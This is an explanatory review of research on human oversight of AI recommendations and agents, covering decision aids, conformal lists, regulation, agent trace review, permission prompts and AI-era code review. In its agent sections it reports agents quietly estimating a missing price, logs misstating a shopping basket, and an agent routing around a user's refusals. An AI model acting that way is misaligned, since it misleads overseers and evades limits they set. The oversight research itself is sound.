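One group saw the AI's recommended price and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not which price it referred to. A third saw labelled evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. For the groups without a recommendation, overreliance means choosing the AI's hidden prediction when it was wrong, and underreliance means choosing a different price when it was right.

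| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence only, price hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Hiding the recommendation seems to account for the whole drop in overreliance, since overreliance barely differed between the second and third groups. The labelled evidence for every price mainly kept people from missing the AI's right answers.

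The third group did significantly better than the other two on the Brier score, which combines accuracy with confidence. All three groups still did badly. A participant who always gave their chosen price a likelihood of 50% would have scored 0.25, whether or not they were right. One reason for the groups' poor scores is that Le and colleagues had picked houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

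In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Those who saw evidence for all three prices used it more than the other groups, and often noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house whose true price was "high", all the evidence pointed to "medium", with strong evidence against "high", and everyone chose "medium". Carefully weighing misleading evidence can therefore lead to the same kind of error as accepting a bad recommendation.

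### Helping pilots before they have to decide

Airline pilots may have to divert to another airport when a passenger falls seriously ill or a system fails. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) studied how AI could help with this choice. He argues that a recommendation forces people to reason backwards, from an answer to the facts that might justify it, so they have to review the AI as well as make the decision. He wants systems to support forward reasoning, from the facts to a decision.

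Eight professional pilots discussed two prototypes with researchers. One ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three. The other never recommended an airport but gave hints about problems at each, such as a short runway or bad weather, even during normal flight. The pilots said they always keep a plan B ready, so they make much of the decision before any emergency. They wouldn't trust an AI blindly, they said, but they didn't want to question every recommendation either, because this would burden them more than it would help.

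*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of a system for helping pilots choose an airport in an emergency, with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The first version recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second gave hints throughout the flight and adjusted them to the emergency, but made no recommendations. The third gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The fourth showed data about the airports without any AI.

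One of the three scenarios contained a trap. Hanover looked like the best place to land by the AI's criteria, but these didn't include the heavy traffic there. Pilots who got only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots without AI. Pilots who got hints during the flight, with or without recommendations at the end, chose it less often than the recommendations-only group but still more often than pilots without AI. The hints didn't recommend anything, but they directed attention to the problems the AI could detect, which didn't include traffic.

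Recommendations alone didn't make pilots faster than hints alone, because the pilots spent the time they saved on reviewing the recommendation. Combining the two did speed up decisions in one scenario, because the pilots already had a plan when the recommendation appeared and needed it only to confirm that plan. An interruption between normal flight and the emergency could undo this advantage by making pilots go back to reviewing the recommendation.

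The 32 pilots were split across four versions, so each group was small. The trap also shows only how people cope when the AI overlooks something, not how many good recommendations they would miss if it gave none. In interviews afterwards, all the pilots liked the hints but disagreed about the recommendations. They praised even the version without AI, because it put information from several sources on one screen. They said that gathering the facts for a diversion is harder than choosing an airport.

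Some jobs have no long quiet phase for preparation. An analyst opening a company's annual report for the first time, for example, has no plan that a recommendation could confirm. A tool could still mark relevant lines as the analyst reads and show its own values only at the end.

### How doctors use different kinds of information

The sepsis study described earlier found that many clinicians follow only part of a recommendation. A follow-up study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), examined how each piece of information on the screen affects a doctor's thinking. The researchers first accompanied six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis patients, using an AI display for three of the patients and no AI for the fourth.

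The AI searched old records for the 100 patients most similar to the current one and used them to produce eight kinds of "reasoning cue". Each display combined one or more of these:

| Cue | What doctors did with it |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | Nothing that the researchers could observe |
| Unusual features of this patient | Looked for more evidence when signs conflicted |
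| Risk of death or of needing a certain drug | With a middling risk, gave a little fluid first to see how the patient responded |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Chose between treatments they already found plausible |
| How often other doctors chose a treatment | Felt reassured, or doubted a plan that few others had chosen |
| Whether most doctors chose the same treatment | Followed the majority, or relied on their own judgement if there was none |
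| Mention of a treatment | Considered an option they might have missed |
| Recommended treatment | Accepted it, adapted it, or found reasons to reject it |

An unusual feature could be useful even when the doctor disagreed with what it seemed to imply. For one patient, the display highlighted a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to give less fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw this investigated further, concluded that the disease had resolved, and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid.

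A display could also influence doctors without recommending anything. For a man whose breathing was getting worse, 12 of the 19 doctors with an AI display considered diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, and nine of them prescribed the drugs. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. All of the AI displays for this patient mentioned diuretics in some way, and the mere mention seemed to be enough. (With groups this small, a difference of this size would arise by chance about 7% of the time.)

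Nobody knows whether these patients would have done better with diuretics, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not try to measure the quality of the decisions. Old records can also mislead. For two patients with low blood pressure, the display showed the lowest risk for giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise it. Many doctors rejected this, and one warned that a plan in the display could make a patient's blood pressure fatally low. A likely explanation is that doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, so patients in the records who received less treatment were healthier to begin with.

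For routine decisions, the doctors expected the AI to confirm the guidelines and otherwise not to interfere. For complicated cases, they wanted figures from identifiable groups of patients that could help them compare plans, but they preferred to see these after forming their own impression.

### Building on a person's own plan

Language models can also respond to reasoning that the user puts into words. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two AI assistants that each participant used for investment decisions. One recommended what to do. The other first asked participants to explain their own plan and then extended it, for example by pointing out something they had overlooked.

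The assistant that extended people's plans fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. The one that made recommendations took less effort to use and offered more new ideas. A weakness of extending the user's plan is that the AI is less likely to suggest options the user hasn't considered.

### Deciding first and hearing objections

In critiquing, the person decides first, and the system comments only if it detects a problem. PRAIM's safety net in breast screening works this way. Cognitive forcing can also require people to decide first, but it then shows everyone the AI's answer, even when it matches theirs.

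Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, tested critiquing software in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to find out which antibodies in the patient's blood could attack the donor's red cells. They mix the patient's serum with a panel of test cells and work out which antibodies would explain the pattern of reactions. If the serum doesn't react with a cell that carries a certain marker, for example, the technologist can usually rule out the antibody against that marker. The software let technologists record each step on screen and alerted them immediately if a step looked wrong. Those who worked with critiquing made fewer mistakes than those who worked without it.

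A critic that comments on individual steps is easier to check than one that rejects the final answer. If it flags an antibody that the evidence doesn't rule out, the technologist can recheck that antibody's column of the panel. The technologist already knows the case, so they can judge the comment without starting from scratch.

In an invented example of critiquing at the bank, the analyst extracts 1,000 values by hand and gets 2% wrong. The tool extracts the same values without showing them to the analyst and gets 5% wrong, with errors independent of the analyst's. The tool flags each disagreement, about 70 in all, and the analyst is wrong in about 20 of them. That is a much better rate than that of most drug alerts, and if the analyst settles every disagreement correctly, at most one or two wrong values should remain. But the analyst has still extracted every value by hand and then rechecked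 70 of them. Critiquing can make careful work more accurate, but it saves no time, so it suits tasks that a person would do anyway.

### Short lists with a guarantee

A system can also return a list of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often such lists include the right one. Statisticians call this list a prediction set, and the usual way to produce one is conformal prediction.

Suppose a model gives every possible diagnosis a probability, and a hospital has 99 old cases with confirmed diagnoses. The hospital calculates a score for each old case:

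score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.

It then sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.85. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This works even with a poor model, although the lists will be longer.

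The guarantee holds on average over many patients, not for each kind of patient. The list could contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time for common conditions and only half the time for a rare one. The guarantee also fails if the hospital's mix of patients changes. And when the list contains only one diagnosis, the doctor again receives a single recommendation.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, adapted the method to conversations in which the person proposes a list first and the AI answers with its own. They wanted the AI to keep the right answer if the person already had it, and to add it if the person didn't. For a single exchange, the two requirements are

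P(right answer missing from the AI's list | person had it) ≤ ε,

P(right answer on the AI's list | person lacked it) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses ε and δ. In longer conversations, the algorithm learns the right answer after each task and adjusts. If the AI dropped an answer that the person had right, it becomes more generous about keeping the person's answers, and otherwise it becomes slightly stricter. Noorani and colleagues prove that after T tasks, the share of tasks with such an error exceeds the target by at most (1 + η) / (ηT), where η sets how strongly the algorithm adjusts after each task. With η = 0.1, that is about one percentage point after 1,000 tasks but 55 points after 20, so the promise means little at first. It also requires someone to find out the right answer every time.

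A test of the method involved 50 people and 1,000 tasks. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and gave a range of three numbers as their guess for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. They then saw a list of possible counts from an AI that had analysed a blurred or otherwise degraded version of the image. After seeing the image again for half a second, they revised their guess, received a second list and gave a final range.

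In the group with the strictest targets, participants whose first range contained the right number dropped it in 5.1% of cases when the AI's list included it and in 35.3% when the list left it out. The second figure must be based on few cases, probably around 20, because the algorithm was set to make this error in only 5% of tasks. Those images may also have been harder, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway. In another group, participants whose first range missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI's list included it and 6.4% when it did not.

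People therefore seem to treat an omission as advice against an answer. The guarantee limits how often the list misleads them, but it doesn't apply to their decisions. The experiment had no group that worked alone and none that received a single AI answer, so it can't show whether lists lead to better decisions than either.

### What people lose without a recommendation

Like forced pauses, these designs can do more harm than good if the AI is usually right. In the house price experiment, people agreed with the AI less often when shown evidence for all three prices than when shown a recommendation. Agreement fell by about 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and by about 7 when it was right. Even if everyone who avoided the AI's wrong price had chosen the right one, showing evidence would produce more correct decisions only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in four. If the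 AI were wrong one time in twenty, like the bank's tool, showing evidence would lower accuracy by about five percentage points. This rough calculation assumes that people would respond to a better AI in the same way, which is doubtful.

How much longer people take without a verdict depends on the task. In the house price experiment, people took no longer with evidence than with recommendations, but they had to look at each house and enter likelihoods either way. The analyst would take only slightly longer with a link to the right line alone than with the link and the tool's value, if the analyst would have checked the value anyway. A programmer who needed a thousand-line program would have to write all of it if the tool supplied evidence and no code.

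Many users also want to know what to do. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 interview and observation studies of AI tools for clinicians. Tools that recommended something specific, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test, were generally better received. An emergency doctor said of one sepsis risk score that "most of us ignore it", because it didn't help with the next step. But clinicians were uneasy about systems that gave orders, and one thought such a system seemed "designed to replace doctors". These opinions about usefulness don't show which tools led to better treatment.

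The pilots' results suggest a compromise in which the system first helps people form a plan and only then makes a recommendation, which they can compare with their own plan. The drawback is that people must form a plan every time, even in the many cases where the AI would have been right.

### What the rules require

In the United States, some decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a medical device and is exempt from most device rules. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

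Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, software that listed treatment options could be exempt from the device rules, but software that gave a single directive could not. This was partly because the FDA thought a single answer was more likely to cause automation bias. The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other conditions.

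The old policy encouraged developers to add options, which doesn't necessarily help. One doctor in the sepsis study complained about being shown treatments that no reasonable colleague would choose. But under the new policy, the developer has to judge in advance that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer may not realize if that judgement is wrong.

The condition about independent review comes closer to addressing the verification cliff, but it concerns whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, not how long that takes. The FDA recommends, among other things, a plain-language description of how the software works. As Fok and Weld argued about explanations in general, such a description may not help a doctor check whether the answer for this patient is right.

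Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Developers must enable the people overseeing these systems to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. The Act doesn't forbid recommendations. A "reject" button lets people override the output, but they will rarely have grounds to press it if checking the output takes an afternoon. Enabling people to interpret the output correctly could therefore matter more than letting them override it.

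These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

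## What changes when the result is an agent's long chain of actions?

An AI agent is a system that works through a task by itself, for example by searching websites, opening files and running code. The bank analyst could ask an agent to compare the company's net debt with that of five competitors. The agent would find six annual reports, extract figures from each, convert the currencies and return a short table.

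The table looks no harder to check than the ten values from a single report. But each figure now depends on choices the analyst never saw, such as which year's report the agent opened and which exchange rate it used. An early mistake can also spoil everything that follows. If a task takes 30 actions and each is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the agent gets through all of them without an error only 74% of the time. (Agents repair some of their own mistakes, and not every wrong action affects the result.)

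Most agents show a trace, a record of the steps they took. Visible steps made checking feel easier in the data analysis experiment described earlier. But an agent's trace can contain dozens of descriptions and screenshots, and reading them all can take longer than doing the task by hand. The analyst can therefore face the verification cliff again, even with the evidence on the screen.

### What people miss in a trace

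*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in traces. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) that controls a web browser, runs code and handles files while the user watches or does something else.

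In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes made errors, and excluded attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts that person and agent together got wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
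| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Most of the errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

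Other participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website, which defeated the purpose, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. An estimated ticket price looks much like a real one, so it gave them no reason to open the trace.

The failure rates depend heavily on the tasks and on how strictly one defines failure. Only one of the ten appetizer lists was fully correct, but the researchers accepted three others as reasonable, and one participant knowingly settled for an incomplete list. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the study can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes alone.

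### How a reasonable process excuses a wrong answer

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. For the aquarium, one assumption could be that the family doesn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

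In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of these summaries. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |

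(The times include thinking aloud and typing a reason. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.)

Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have done best because its tasks were easier. Participants' reasons for accepting answers are more informative. Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another believed an answer because the steps seemed logical.

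The aquarium task shows what is wrong with this reasoning. A sensible person would look up the prices of the passes and the daily tickets, multiply the daily prices by four visits and subtract. The agent's flowchart would show the same steps whether it found the child's price or made one up, so a person could use it to check the method but would miss the error in how the agent carried it out.

A process summary can still reveal a missing step. One participant rejected an answer because the task required the agent to check whether a review's author had children, and it never did. Participants also struggled when a summary gave too little detail about the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

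### Faster checking, more confidence and the same errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the matching passage and screenshot, with the relevant part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the existing one. Half the answers were wrong.

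The interface appeared to speed up error finding (Hedges' g = −0.65), but accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it than with the existing interface (g = 0.85). The published averages also make it possible to work out the number of errors caught:

| | Existing interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
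| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants therefore caught the same number of errors with either interface. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they no longer rejected two correct answers.

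The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. With the existing interface, people felt clearly less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide what to recheck. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. The green ticks may be one reason. The researchers wrote the requirements by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

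With only 12 participants, the time saving could easily be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just reached statistical significance. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, and it means some participants were redoing the work instead of checking it. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

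### Where can a person step in?

A person doesn't have to wait for the finished result. Magentic-UI lets users step in at four points, and each makes a different kind of error easy to see:

| Point | What the person can judge | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Whether the steps suit the task | The agent carries out a good step badly |
| Approving single actions | Whether one action may go ahead | Harmless actions add up to a wrong answer |
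| Taking over | Whether the current step is going well | The person isn't watching at the right moment |
| Reviewing the outcome | Whether the answer is right | The error is hidden in the trace, or the action is irreversible |

Before Magentic-UI starts a task, it writes a plan in plain language that the user can edit line by line. Suppose a user asks it to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and it plans to search Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's website sells the official charger, they can correct the plan in seconds, before the agent spends several minutes on the wrong website. Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that planning together will reduce the need for later corrections and close monitoring.

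The evidence on plans is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible. The flowchart had the same weakness, but with plans it appears before the agent has done anything.

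Taking over requires the user to notice a problem in time. Magentic-UI's users can pause it and operate its browser themselves, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. However, most participants in the first trace study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. The agent can also ask for help, but when it should interrupt is still an open question. Its developers chose to let it ask only when a request is unclear or when its other attempts have failed. An agent that estimates a missing price doesn't register a failure, so the estimate wouldn't prompt it to ask.

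*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people move back and forth between planning and execution. It is a document editor for scientists in which a researcher and an agent share a plan, and either can take each step. The agent might search for papers on a topic, and the researcher then adds two that it missed and chooses which ones matter. The agent then summarizes the corrected list. If the papers lead to a different question, the researcher can change the remaining steps or rerun an earlier one.

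Cocoa lets researchers accept an agent's work one step at a time and correct a mistake before later steps build on it. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, it gave people more control than a chat-based tool and was as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent. But more control doesn't necessarily help people find more errors, and checking still takes time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting outputs than on any other kind of interaction.

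### Permission prompts

Agents that act on the world often ask for permission first. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent must ask before it uploads a file, for example, but not before it scrolls down a page. Clicking a button may or may not have lasting effects, so a language model decides whether the user needs to approve each click. When asked, the user can only approve or refuse, so the prompt is an all-or-nothing interface for a single action. In the first trace study, four of the 12 participants wanted to propose an alternative instead.

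Coding agents can ask for approval so often that users let them act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

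These figures describe cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often people approve a prompt. A high approval rate would also be hard to interpret, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Researchers could test whether people still read the prompts by mixing in a few requests that a careful user would refuse.

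Skipping the prompts can also be sensible when reading them takes more effort than it is worth. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes 10 seconds, one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, and a careful reader catches 80% of those. The user then spends about three and a half hours reading for every harmful action prevented (10 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 12,500 seconds). That is worthwhile if the action would delete a company's database, but not if it would spoil a file that the user can restore in a minute.

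One remedy is to ask users about the whole plan instead of every command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts about plans and file changes also tend to give users more information than prompts for single commands, which usually show only the raw command. Another remedy is to let software decide, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over.

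Refusing an agent's request is also less final than rejecting a finished result. If the analyst rejects ten extracted values, those values stay out of the bank's records. But when one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent tried another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

### Code review when output doubles

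Software companies already have a procedure for checking other people's work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, colleagues review it, and someone merges it into the shared code. Reviewers can ask for corrections, but merging is a yes-or-no decision.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and their 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The increase was not necessarily all due to AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

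| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers dealt with much of the extra load by approving without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

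If the 89% human review rate applies to the starting volume of pull requests, the number that people reviewed more than doubled as the volume tripled. The number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, because the unreviewed share also rose from 11% to 32%.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and the merge rate stayed fairly flat. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If many merged changes had immediately broken the company's product, someone would probably have had to revert them.

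Flat rates show much less about whether the reviews were any good. Lenient reviewers or automatic approval can keep the merge rate high whatever the quality of the changes. The revert rate leaves out mistakes that nobody notices. It can also fall while developers have more changes to undo, if the total number of changes grows faster. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, reverts per developer had grown by a factor of about 1.4 and all pull requests per developer by 1.8. Neither rate captures code that works but will be hard to maintain.

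The flat rates also have several possible explanations. Human reviewers may never have caught many serious faults, AI reviewers may now catch the faults that people used to catch, or missed faults may not have surfaced yet. To tell these apart, the company could ask experts to examine a random sample of merged changes, some reviewed by a person and some not.

Trust in AI-written code does not fully explain the fall in human review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The company had also begun sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which is a form of deferral.

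Studies of other projects disagree about how closely people look at AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organizations, the human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by people, yet projects merged them faster.

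*On Autopilot?* (2026) suggests that the attention AI-written code gets depends on who submits it. In the open-source projects it examined, 79% of merged pull requests that a person had produced with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Those that an agent had produced alone got more attention. Colleagues may assume that a person who submits AI-written code has already checked it, even if that person only skimmed it.

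### Limiting human attention to four decisions

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a way to check AI-produced research when there is too much for people to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts written by AI. About 42% of their main results came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. But Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes its formal statement. If an AI translated "odd number" as "prime number" in that statement, Lean could accept the proof of a different theorem.

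Under the proposal, software checks each claim and a further audit looks for mismatches between the claim and what the software tested. A person steps in at four points:

1. Before the checks, they state the claims, any interpretation that matters, and what would count as success.
2. After the checks, they review how the software interpreted ambiguous claims.
3. After the audit, they decide what to do about each mismatch, for example whether to repeat the check or change the claim.
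4. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts and confirm the record of who decided what.

Eigner and colleagues illustrate why a person is needed with the claim that the maximum of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded value. Their system tested both readings, and two of its three tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. Only the claim's author can say which was intended, but answering takes seconds and doesn't require reading a proof.

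This resembles the list of assumptions in the trace studies, except that the person settles the assumptions instead of just seeing them. In the aquarium task, a similar system could calculate the savings for residents and for non-residents and ask the family which applies.

Eigner and colleagues have not tested the proposal on users. They ran the software checks on two short mathematical claims, without the audit or the final record, and call this an illustration. They haven't measured how many mismatches the method finds or how much human time it takes. The four decision points could also require a great many decisions, because a large batch of results may contain hundreds of ambiguous claims. Eigner and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on claims with several readings or conflicting results. But the same AI writes the input for all the tools, so it can repeat the same misreading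 of a claim in every input. The tools' results will then match, and nothing in the record will prompt anyone to check that claim.
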